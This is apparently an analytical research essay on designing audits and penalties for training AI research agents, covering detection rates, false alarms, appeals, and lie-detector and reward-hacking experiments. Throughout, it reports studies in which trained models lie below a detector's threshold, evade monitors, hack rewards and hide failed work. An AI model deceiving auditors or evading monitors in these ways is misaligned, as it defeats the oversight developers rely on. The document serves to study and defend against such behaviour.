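Starting from the case where honesty doesn't pay, with a detection rate of 0.4, the developer could reach the same incentive by three routes:

| Change | *qL*(*d* − *f*) | Average penalty on honest work | Standard deviation of that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Audit 20 per cent of outputs instead of 10 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
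| Raise the penalty from 4 to 8 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Raise the detection rate from 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Raising *L* takes no extra auditor time, but it makes the reward noisier, because one honest output in a hundred now loses 8 points to a false alarm. Raising *q* adds less noise but doubles the auditors' workload. Only a higher detection rate strengthens the incentive without penalising honest researchers more through false alarms.

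But better audits usually take longer. If the auditors' hours are fixed and an audit with a detection rate of 0.7 takes twice as long as one with 0.4, the developer can audit only half as many outputs, and *qL*(*d* − *f*) stays at 0.12. The slower audit is still better for errors that the quick one rarely catches. With a detection rate of 0.15, the developer would have to audit every output at a penalty of 4 just to break even. If the detection rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate, neither more auditing nor a larger penalty can make honesty the better strategy.

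The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of a rare penalty. Standard GRPO divides each output's difference from its group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group holds four honest outputs and four wrong ones, the wrong ones each score 0.2 higher before any penalty, and an audit catches 80 per cent of errors. In 69 per cent of such groups the audits penalise nothing, and the division enlarges the 0.2 advantage so that each wrong output is one standard deviation above the average. In the other groups the division shrinks the large penalty. On average, training favours the wrong outputs even though *qL*(*d* − *f*) is 0.28, which exceeds the advantage of 0.2, and increasing *L* does not reverse this.

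The distortion is smaller when scores also vary for other reasons, and a developer can leave out the division. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) leave it out of their experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* and report that including it moves the point at which honesty wins. A developer can also train a reward model on the audit results. This turns a rare, large penalty into a small, steady one on every output that resembles the caught errors, but it can't help with errors that the audits never catch.

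### An experiment with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which response a penalty produces. They built about 65,000 conversations in which an AI assistant holds sensitive information and a user asks about it. Each conversation came with a truthful answer and a deceptive one, meaning one that directly contradicts information in the conversation.

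The researchers simulated cheap evaluators that preferred the deceptive answer and expensive ones that preferred the truth. A lie detector, which was a probe of the model's internal activations, decided which answers went to the expensive evaluators. The researchers trained it on the 5 per cent of conversations they had set aside with correct labels. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These rewards set the odds that one answer would be preferred to another, so an undetected lie beat the truth about 73 per cent of the time. By the same formula, a detected lie would win about 12 per cent of the time, although the paper gives 5 per cent.

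The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model. Cundy and Gleave adjusted the detector's threshold to change its detection rate, then trained the model with either GRPO or direct preference optimization (DPO). In GRPO, the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them, while DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs.

By the penalty inequality, honesty should have paid in nearly all of these runs. The detector checks every answer, so *q* is 1. A detected lie earns 3 points less than an undetected one, and an undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth. The false-alarm rate drops out because the expensive evaluators clear truthful answers that the detector flags. The condition is 3*d* > 1, which holds for any detection rate above one-third. On 100 test questions, three of the trained models behaved as follows:

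| Training method | Detection rate before training | Average reward for a lie at that rate | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

Truthful answers earned 1 point in every row, yet the second model lied almost all the time. The inequality fails here because it uses the detection rate for lies in the original data, while nearly all of the trained model's lies scored below the detector's threshold. Once the detector catches fewer than one-third of the model's current lies, lying again earns more on average than telling the truth.

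With GRPO, deception fell abruptly as the detection rate rose. The trained models deceived users in the great majority of answers when the detection rate was below about 0.7, and were mostly honest when it was above 0.9. The untrained model had lied in about 22 per cent of its answers, so training with a good detector made it more honest, even though an undetected lie still earned the highest reward.

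Part of the explanation is that a good detector leaves very few undetected lies in the reward model's training data. At a detection rate of 0.88, even a more capable version of the reward model, which learned from the exact rewards, recognised only about 35 per cent of these lies. Training with this version generally produced more deception at a given detection rate, and the models needed a better detector before they became honest, so the protection depends on the reward model's limitations.

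The results also depended on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which was the honest copy of the model that this stage of training started from. At a detection rate of about 0.68, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in around 90 per cent of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. At about 0.91, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. A developer can't always use a strong penalty, because it also limits what the model can learn. Cundy and Gleave point out that recent training for reasoning models uses ever weaker penalties.

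DPO-trained models lied in fewer than 25 per cent of answers at realistic detection rates, and the strength of the penalty hardly affected this rate. DPO learns from answers written in advance, so the model gets no feedback on whether its own new answers pass the detector, whereas GRPO gives that feedback thousands of times. This advantage of DPO is hard to keep in online training, because the agent learns from the results of its own recent work.

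The GRPO models' lies still left some detectable traces. Many of the second model's answers scored well above truthful ones but below the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Penalising a model's written reasoning carries a similar risk. Cundy and Gleave cite a 2025 finding by OpenAI researchers that a model trained this way can change its reasoning to avoid the monitor.

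### How closely a detector resembles an auditor

Like a lie detector, a human auditor catches some wrong outputs, misses others and raises false alarms, and these errors depend on what the output contains. The penalty inequality requires only these properties, so the central lesson should also apply to human auditors. A detection rate measured before training can be far too high for the outputs that training produces.

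The 0.7 figure should not carry over to other setups, because it depends on the rewards, the data, the reward model and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Human auditors may also start with a lower detection rate, as the evaluators in the 2024 reading task did, although those evaluators had no expert audit to back them up.

A detector of this kind looks for signs that the model itself represents a statement as false. An agent that wrongly believes its phrase-counting script works isn't lying, so even a perfect lie detector would let the paper pass. An auditor is supposed to catch that mistake whatever the agent believes. But the auditor sees only the output and any records that come with it, while the detector has access to the model's internal activations.

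The detector also stayed the same throughout training, whereas auditors can learn to look for a recurring flaw, grow tired, or come to trust an agent that has done well. The simulated cheap evaluators always favoured undetected lies, which is a harsher condition than most auditing involves. The experiment defined deception as contradicting facts in the conversation, which is much easier for the expensive evaluators to judge than whether a safety method will work on a more capable model.

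Experts with limited time can catch many more errors if they check suspicious outputs. Cundy and Gleave consider a case with 120,000 answers, of which 10 per cent are lies. Using a detector that catches 80 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of truthful answers would take 18,000 expert judgements, including those used to train it. A lie would then score −0.4 points on average, compared with 1 point for the truth. If the same number of judgements were spread at random, a lie would score about 1.5 points, more than the truth. But the detector's advantage lasts only while the model doesn't adapt to it. Random audits avoid this problem because a model can't learn which outputs they will select. A developer could reasonably choose most audits by suspicion and the rest at random.

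### Larger models and unfamiliar data

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, repeated the GRPO part of the experiment, using a variant of that algorithm, on models of up to 405 billion parameters. The researchers kept every model at about the same distance from its reference model to make sizes easier to compare. At a detection rate of 0.99, undetected lies fell from 34 per cent of answers for the smallest Llama model (one billion parameters) to 14 per cent for the largest.

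The decline with model size occurred even though, at detection rates up to 0.8, the larger models' reward models became better at favouring undetected lies, as the earlier results would suggest. The larger reference models were more honest to begin with, which outweighed this effect. The decline was clear only at detection rates of 0.8 or more, and the largest model was tested in few runs. Even in the best case, about one answer in seven was an undetected lie.

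The method's main weakness was unfamiliar data. In tests on the eight-billion-parameter model, a detector trained on other models' answers and then applied to the trained model's own flagged more than half of truthful answers at high detection rates. In the example with *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 4, an audit that caught 99 per cent of errors but flagged half of honest work would give a left side of 0.196, just short of the 0.2 needed.

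Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that penalises every flagged answer without asking an expert. Deception didn't rise noticeably, even in a test with a false-alarm rate near 50 per cent, because the rewards still favoured honesty. A flagged truthful answer lost 2 points, so honesty earned more on average than deception if 3*d* − 2*f* was above 1, where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. With *d* at 0.99 and *f* at 0.5, it was 1.97. Cundy and Gleave had seen deception increase again in one preliminary run of this version at a detection rate of 0.95, and suspected that the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about the detector.

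Training on a detector's verdicts has also made a model more accurate. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to find claims that were probably invented and rewarded the model for withdrawing or correcting them. The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer invented claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model initially inventing less, and the other 48 came from corrections made while the probes were still in use. The result therefore supports keeping a detector in use more than relying on what the model learned from it.

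Ordinary tests of detectors don't show how reliable they would be as a source of reward. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates lie detectors on models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, but does not train any model against them. It suggests that stronger claims of reliability may require contests in which models train against the detectors.

### Penalties that are too light or too heavy

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested the choice of *L* more directly in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole that let it collect the reward without solving them. An automatic monitor checked every output, and they varied the size of the penalty and how readily the monitor flagged an output.

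Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, which still raised the model's reward even when it did not evade the monitor. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating more effectively, but as the penalty's share of the total reward grew, training increasingly rewarded evading the monitor. With the heaviest penalties, which were scaled to the monitor's degree of suspicion, 40 per cent of runs ended with a model whose answers were almost all wrong. This fits the arithmetic above, where a larger *L* increases the benefit of both honesty and concealment.

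The kind of errors a monitor made mattered more than its accuracy before training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random errors and found that, at 70 or 90 per cent accuracy, they did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate at the start. With the 90 per cent simulated monitor, cheating earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Four AI judges performed similarly in tests before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it. When one judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent, so a judge kept out of training can share the same weakness.

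The developer can also reduce *g*, the advantage of wrong work, by giving the agent tasks that it can do. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems but in only 60 per cent of runs on the easy ones. The researchers think that more frequent success gives training more correct answers to reinforce. Research agents can't work only on easy questions, but a developer can avoid training them mostly on questions they have no realistic chance of answering.

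Bottman and Oblomkov examine the same balance by looking at the reward for honesty. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a program is correct. Saying "correct" always earns *b*, because the reward function has no way to verify that answer. Saying "buggy" earns *r* if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. If the model finds such an input with probability *p*, honesty about a buggy program has the higher expected reward when *pr* > *b*. In seven sets of experiments on small models, covering logic, programming and school mathematics, honesty never collapsed when *pr*/*b* started above 1.

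Below the threshold of 1, honesty usually collapsed, but some runs just under it recovered because the model learned to support its honest answers better before it stopped giving them. To check this explanation, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement. Every such run below the threshold collapsed. Two schemes that offer the same incentive at the start can therefore lead to opposite results, depending on whether better evidence increases the reward.

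The order of training also mattered. On harder logic problems, models that first trained with a generous reward for honesty stayed at least 67 per cent honest after the researchers cut the reward to just below the original threshold. Models trained at the lower reward from the start were at most 47 per cent honest after 160 steps. The experiment varied rewards, not audits, so it only suggests that auditors should use more of their budget early, while the agent still makes honest attempts that can be reinforced.

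Increasing the reward for honesty also helps only up to a point. When *pr*/*b* reached 3, the two programming models recognised correct programs as correct only 45 and 52 per cent of the time, and labelled most of the rest buggy. Their honesty would have looked excellent if measured only on buggy programs. Likewise, an agent rewarded too heavily for reporting problems may start reporting them in research that has none.

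## Keeping false alarms from removing honest work

A penalty for errors also falls on correct outputs that auditors mistake for wrong ones. The share of penalised outputs that are honest depends on how common errors are and how skilled the auditors are. In the following hypothetical example, auditors examine 1,000 outputs. They catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly fail 10 per cent of the correct ones, all of which are honest.

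| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs failed | Honest outputs failed | Honest share of all failed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 23% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 86% |

The auditors are equally good in every row, but if training cuts the share of wrong outputs from 30 to 2 per cent, the share of failed outputs that are honest rises from about a quarter to 86 per cent. A developer who then treats every failed output as evidence of misconduct will be wrong about six times in seven.

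The penalty may still work, because the penalty inequality doesn't contain the base rate. But false alarms probably don't occur at random. If they did, every kind of honest work would lose the same amount on average, so training wouldn't favour one kind over another.

### How selection removes unusual work

Suppose that 20 per cent of an agent's correct outputs use an unusual method. Auditors approve 55 per cent of these and 85 per cent of ordinary correct work. These numbers are also invented, and each round of training again multiplies a kind's share by its approval rate. After *n* rounds, the ratio of unusual to ordinary correct work is

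$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\left(\frac{0.55}{0.85}\right)^{n}$$

| Round | Unusual share of correct work | False-alarm rate over all correct work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 15.8% |

The false-alarm rate falls even though the auditors have not become better at judging work, because the honest work they tend to wrongly fail has become rare. A developer who tracked only that rate would think the auditing was improving.

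Correcting the auditors at round 5, so that they approved both kinds of work equally often, would only keep the share of unusual work at 2.8 per cent. To raise it again, the developer would have to favour unusual work for a while or go back to an earlier copy of the agent. The loss is easy to overlook because all the remaining work in this example is correct. It matters most when the usual methods share a false assumption, as in the ten papers on scheming, and the developer needs a paper that doesn't rely on it.

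This example, like the earlier one, assumes fixed approval rates, though a real agent might learn to explain its unusual methods better. Auditors may also be right to be wary of unfamiliar methods if those fail more often than familiar ones.

### Which honest work is most exposed

The best evidence on unfamiliar methods comes from peer review, though it is indirect. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals and found that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals accepted 62 of 1,008 submissions, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. The accepted articles received more citations on average, but the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited articles, 12 of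 them without sending them to reviewers.

The journals had accepted only 62 of the 819 published articles, so if they had chosen at random, they would still have rejected all of the top 14 about a third of the time. That last result therefore doesn't show that the journals were hostile to outstanding work, though it does suggest that skill at sorting ordinary submissions may not extend to exceptional ones. Citations also measure influence rather than correctness, and some of the rejected articles may have suited a specialist journal better.

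EASE's *B* (2016), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, concludes more broadly from the study that strategies for raising the average quality of published science may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional work. But Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes research on economics journals in which papers with better reviews were more likely to be among the most cited 2 per cent. Even among rejected papers, those with higher scores later received more citations. So reviewers recognise much important work, and a gap as large as 30 points between ordinary and unusual work is an assumption of the example, not an estimate.

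Negative results are also at risk of rejection because people judge a decision partly by how it turned out, even when the outcome is poor evidence of whether the decision was sensible. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment on medical decisions, also describes how basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow and uninformative one. An auditor could make the same mistake with a well-designed experiment that found no effect, though this is an inference from other kinds of judgement. Some negative results do deserve rejection. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study presented weak negative results as real findings, and the experts were right to object.

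Grading that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else discourages language models from stating uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. In the tenth, a language model scores answers on a scale, and an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

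Kalai and colleagues studied benchmarks, not auditors, and they argued from incentives without training a model under each kind of grading. But an auditor who can only approve or reject is in the same position as those benchmarks, unless the instructions explain when "the evidence doesn't settle this" deserves approval.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering pays when

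$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. At a target of 0.75, a wrong answer therefore costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3).

With human auditors, the rule rewards an agent for being confident that they will approve its work, rather than that the work is correct. With the 0.75 target and the approval rates used so far, ordinary correct work scores 0.85 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.4 on average. Unusual correct work scores −0.8, so an agent that was certain of an unusual result would do better to say that it didn't know. A persuasive error that auditors approve 90 per cent of the time scores 0.6. Confidence targets could therefore do harm when the grader is guessing, although they work well when the grader knows the answer.

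There is less evidence about admitted mistakes. The closest experiment is Williams and colleagues' booking task, in which training on simulated users' ratings taught the model to hide failed bookings.

### Why punishing an admission teaches silence

Suppose an agent finds a fault in an experiment it has already finished. The auditor is certain to learn of the fault if the agent reports it, but might miss it otherwise. So if a developer punishes reported and unreported faults equally, the agent faces a higher expected penalty for being honest.

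Suppose approved work earns 1, failed work earns 0, and auditors find 40 per cent of unreported mistakes. Staying silent about a mistake then earns 0.6 on average, while admitting it earns 0 if auditors fail any output with a known mistake. If a developer tries to be stricter by lowering the score for failed work to −1, silence earns 0.2 on average and admission earns −1, so the advantage of silence doubles from 0.6 to 1.2.

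Waiving the penalty when the agent confesses isn't enough here, because confessing would earn 0, less than the 0.2 for staying silent. The developer has to reward the confession, raise the penalty for hidden mistakes further, or detect more of those mistakes. At a detection rate above 50 per cent, silence would earn less than 0, and waiving the penalty would be enough.

Training makes admissions rarer whenever drafts without them get higher rewards. As with other kinds of concealment, this can happen without the agent considering whether to confess.

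### What experiments show about the two kinds of error

It would be useful to know whether a false alarm does more damage than a missed error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a language model to write short Python programs while corrupting the results of the tests that scored them. In their main runs, each time they scored a group of 16 answers, they reversed all the test results for that group with probability *p*.

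The model tolerated this noise surprisingly well. With clean results, its average score on 90 held-out problems was 0.890 late in training. At noise rates up to 20 per cent the average stayed within 1 percentage point of that, and at 30 per cent it was about 2 points lower. At 40 per cent the model's best score was about 8 points below the clean runs, and at 50 per cent about 30 points below. The researchers don't claim a general threshold, because with so few runs the true loss at 20 per cent noise could be almost 3 points.

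This happens because this kind of training compares answers within a group. Reversing the results for a whole group makes the best answer look like the worst, which reverses the training signal. If each group is reversed with probability *p*, the average signal over many groups is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one, so it still points the right way as long as *p* is below one-half. An auditor's false alarm is different because it usually rejects one output while the others in its group pass. When Plesner and colleagues reversed results for single answers at a rate of 10 per cent, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups, though the lower figure comes from only two runs.

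They also varied the two kinds of error separately, in 25 combinations, and neither kind consistently lowered the best score more than the other. With false alarms at 50 per cent and missed errors at 5 per cent, the best score was 0.896, compared with 0.878 when the rates were swapped. With rates of 50 and 15 per cent, it was 0.860 when false alarms were more frequent and 0.886 when missed errors were.

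Plesner and colleagues warn against using these numbers to prefer one kind of error over the other in general. Each setting had essentially one run, and the design can't separate the effects of the two errors. A false alarm failed every answer in the group, and a missed error passed every answer. Either way, all 16 answers scored the same, so the model learned nothing about which was better. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal unchanged, apart from a small complication over badly formatted answers.

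Their runs with AI judges show that training can go badly even when the judge rarely rejects correct work. Two judges each approved more than 90 per cent of correct test results. Training with the larger judge reached a best score of 0.871, but training with the smaller one peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the scores that judge gave kept rising. The smaller judge's approvals were less reliable, but with only one run per judge, the comparison can't isolate the cause of the difference.

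### Sending rejected answers to a second check

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied something close to an appeal. Its main checker used fixed rules to compare a model's final answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Such checkers rarely approve wrong answers but often reject correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 instead of 1/3. The paper cites an analysis in which more than 38 per cent of the answers rejected by a checker of this kind were correct.

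They sent about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion. The table gives the average percentage of problems that each trained model solved at the first attempt, over six benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Rules only | Rules and appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
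| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone lowered the scores of three of the four models. A likely reason, which Cai and colleagues didn't test directly, is that the second check let wrong answers through. On a sample of 500 answers, the rules rejected 52 correct ones and approved no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 81 correct ones and approved 168 wrong ones.

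The version in the last column used the appeals to estimate the false-alarm rate *f*, and then changed how strongly each verdict affected training. An approved answer gets a weight of *f* and a rejected one a weight of *f* − 1. For a correct answer, the average weight is

$$(1-f)\,f+f\,(f-1)=0$$

so false alarms no longer push correct answers down on balance, while wrong answers still get a negative weight on average. This version did better than the rules alone for all four models. The paper is inconsistent about whether successful appeals also restored the answer's reward in these runs, which makes it harder to say what the appeals themselves contributed.

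The gains are also a little puzzling, because the correction amounts to subtracting the same constant from every reward, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that in theory this leaves the average update unchanged. The benefit must depend on practical details, such as how the training program handles small batches and limits large updates.

Another of their tests more closely simulates a prejudiced auditor. The false-alarm rate was 5 per cent for answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others, the missed-error rate was 20 per cent in every format, and the same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict. Without the correction, training lowered the smallest Qwen model's score from 20.3 per cent to 17.6 per cent. With it, the model reached 31.9 per cent. The low uncorrected score is striking because correct answers in every format were still more likely to be approved than wrong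 ones. No matching run had evenly spread false alarms, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from their uneven distribution.

### From automatic checkers to human suspicion

In both experiments, the researchers could check the noisy verdicts against unit tests or known answers. An auditor judging whether a safety method will work on a more capable model has no such check, so the numerical results, including the 20 per cent noise rate, don't apply to that auditor's work.

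The tolerance for random noise probably carries over to tired or hurried auditors, but it is much less reassuring about suspicious ones. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise at every encounter and say they didn't model persistent blind spots, but an auditor who distrusts an unfamiliar method will probably keep distrusting it.

Cai and colleagues' correction has a similar limit. In the example with unusual work, the average false-alarm rate is 21 per cent. A correction based on that average would give ordinary correct work an average weight of +0.06 and unusual correct work −0.24. The average over all correct work is zero, as intended, but the 30-point gap between the two kinds is unchanged. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in an appendix and recommend improving the checker itself when its errors depend on superficial cues.

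Avoiding false alarms can also do more harm in research than in a math task. A model that stops writing decimals because a checker rejects them can still give the same answer as a fraction, but a research agent that drops an unfamiliar method to avoid suspicion loses whatever the method could have found, which is a case of overjustification.

### What protection costs in missed errors

Every protection for honest work also lets some errors through. The next table uses the same 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. The assumptions about each protection are invented. The last column is the penalty rate for wrong outputs minus the rate for honest ones.

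| Arrangement | Errors that escape a penalty | Honest outputs penalised | Difference in penalty rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 4 | 98 | 0.70 |
| Appeal to an independent, equally accurate auditor | 7 | 10 | 0.63 |
| No update on doubtful cases | 12 | 20 | 0.38 |
| Penalty only for a fault the auditor can name | 8 | 49 | 0.55 |

Allowing an appeal before a penalty seems worthwhile here, because it saves 88 honest outputs and lets only about three more errors through. If 30 per cent of outputs were wrong, the same appeal would save 63 honest outputs and let 48 errors through, so appeals make more sense once an agent is already fairly reliable.

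The appeal works less well for persuasive errors than the average suggests. If one auditor catches an error 40 per cent of the time, two auditors will both catch it only 16 per cent of the time, and the difference in penalty rates between work with that error and correct work falls from 0.30 to 0.15. The appeal also slows the loss of unusual work but doesn't stop it. With two independent hearings, unusual work's share after five rounds would be 8.3 per cent instead of 2.8. The benefit would be smaller if the auditors distrust the same methods, as auditors from the same field may well do.

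Appeals may be better heard by a fresh auditor who hasn't seen the original verdict and so has no earlier score to defend. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, note that the evidence on whether authors' replies are useful is mixed, and that people often complain that reviewers change their scores too little. The agent shouldn't argue its own case if the result feeds back into training, because that would reward persuasive appeals. It also helps if the original auditor writes down the reason for the rejection. Nikolic, in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, argues that in scientific publishing the most discretionary decisions are the hardest to check, and that journals should record the basis for their judgements and measure how reliable those judgements are.

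**Making no update on doubtful cases** means that an output the auditor can't decide about is neither rewarded nor penalized. The table assumes that auditors would call doubtful half of the errors they now catch and four-fifths of their false alarms. Auditors still approve only four errors, but eight more go unpunished because they are called doubtful. At the audit rate and penalty in the earlier example, honesty is the better strategy only if the difference in penalty rates is above 0.5, and here it is 0.38. An agent could then benefit from leaving auditors undecided, for instance by making its claims too vague to test.

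Abstaining on doubtful outputs helps only if the training method treats them as neutral. If the developer trains only on approved outputs, leaving out a doubtful one has the same effect as rejecting it. Even when doubtful outputs are treated as neutral, training still favors ordinary work that keeps earning approval, so abstention reduces the pressure on unusual research but doesn't remove it.

**Separate ratings for correctness and suspicion** keep an auditor's unease from lowering the reward. One rating records whether the auditor can identify a fault in the claims or methods, and only this rating affects the reward. The other records whether something seems wrong, and a high score sends the output to an expert audit. The table assumes that auditors can name a fault in three-quarters of the errors they now catch, and that they wrongly name one in half of their false alarms. Four more errors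 would then be approved unless the expert audit caught them. To find those four, experts would have to review 53 suspicious outputs, 49 of them honest. If they don't have time, nobody will act on the suspicion ratings.

**Protected reward for disclosure** means that an agent earns a fixed amount for admitting a mistake, and auditors can't reduce it because of what the agent disclosed. The amount is hard to set. If approved work earns 1, failed work earns −1 and auditors detect 40 per cent of mistakes, the amount has to exceed the 0.2 that an agent earns on average by staying silent. Ordinary correct work earns 0.7 on average, so the amount can exceed 0.2 and still be well below that. But unusual correct work earns only 0.1, so an agent with an unusual result would do better to confess to a mistake it hadn't made, much as Bottman and Oblomkov's over-rewarded models reported bugs in correct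 programs. Reducing false alarms on unusual work therefore has to come before, or together with, rewarding admissions.

Disclosure can also make auditors less careful. An agent might admit a trivial error and leave out a serious one, and an auditor impressed by its candour might not look further. If admissions led auditors to catch 70 per cent of the remaining errors instead of 80 per cent, they would miss six errors in the example instead of four. The developer can limit this by protecting only the disclosed error and auditing the rest of the output as strictly as any other output.

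## Testing the auditors before and during training

How much an appeal or a heavier penalty helps depends on how often auditors miss errors and raise false alarms. The examples so far used invented rates. A developer should measure the real rates before using any ratings as rewards, by giving auditors outputs already known to be correct or incorrect. Training changes the outputs, so the developer has to repeat the measurement as training proceeds, partly with auditors and checks that never contribute to the reward.

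### Starting with known answers

The simplest test material is a sound paper with an error planted in it, together with an unaltered copy. The altered copy tests for missed errors and the unaltered one for false alarms. The developer can also use finished research whose results others have since replicated or overturned, as long as the auditors don't know the outcome. Planted errors are easy to make and the developer knows exactly where they are, but they include only mistakes that somebody thought of, while finished research includes mistakes that the researchers themselves missed.

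Medical journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors for decades. In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent reports commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that average.

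Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or about 30 per cent. They most often noticed biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this flaw, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who didn't reject it.

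Such counts can understate what reviewers notice. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from one of the BMJ's experiments recalled calling the paper unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. This reviewer would score only three errors despite reaching the right verdict. In training, the verdict sets the reward, so the developer should measure how often auditors approve wrong work as well as how many faults they list.

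The number of errors in a test paper matters for the same reason. If a reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of finding each error, independently of the others, they will find at least one of nine errors 96 per cent of the time, but if the paper has only one error, they will miss it 70 per cent of the time. Testing auditors on a paper with many errors therefore makes them look far better at rejecting wrong work than they would be with the deception paper, whose only serious flaw is its scoring script.

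A developer whose auditors test poorly can't count on a workshop to improve them. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers face-to-face training and others a self-taught package, and neither had more than a slight effect. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on report quality, though the results varied widely between trials. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests that longer programmes might do better, and proposes using test manuscripts to measure how well reviewers find faults. A developer could use the same manuscripts to choose auditors by their results.

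The developer should keep separate results for each kind of error, because an average detection rate can hide one kind that nearly always passes.

### Errors planted in recent papers

Most recent tests of this sort examine AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93. Running the same model three times turned up nothing new, so the gain came from combining different systems.

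All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence. A research agent that reports only the best of twenty runs makes the same kind of omission. Litvak's first version of the test contained mostly inserted mistakes and was too easy, so a developer who plants only visible mistakes may also overestimate how well an auditor performs.

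Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were right. A reviewer that objected to everything could score well on such a test, although its verdicts would be useless as a reward.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had 12 systems review both the altered and unaltered versions. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The highest detection rate was 70.6 per cent in astrophysics and 81.1 per cent in machine learning. One system, a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews of machine-learning papers, found fewer than 2 per cent of the errors, so a model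 can learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find mistakes.

Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10 per cent, but this is the share of a system's criticisms that were wrong. A developer needs to know the share of correct papers that the system would reject. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, made 106 criticisms of the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and only three of them (2.8 per cent) were clearly false. If each of the three concerned a different paper and was serious enough to justify rejecting it, Skepthical would have wrongly rejected 20 per cent of the papers. Other AI models made most of the judgements behind these figures, and a person checked only the detection results for one paper.

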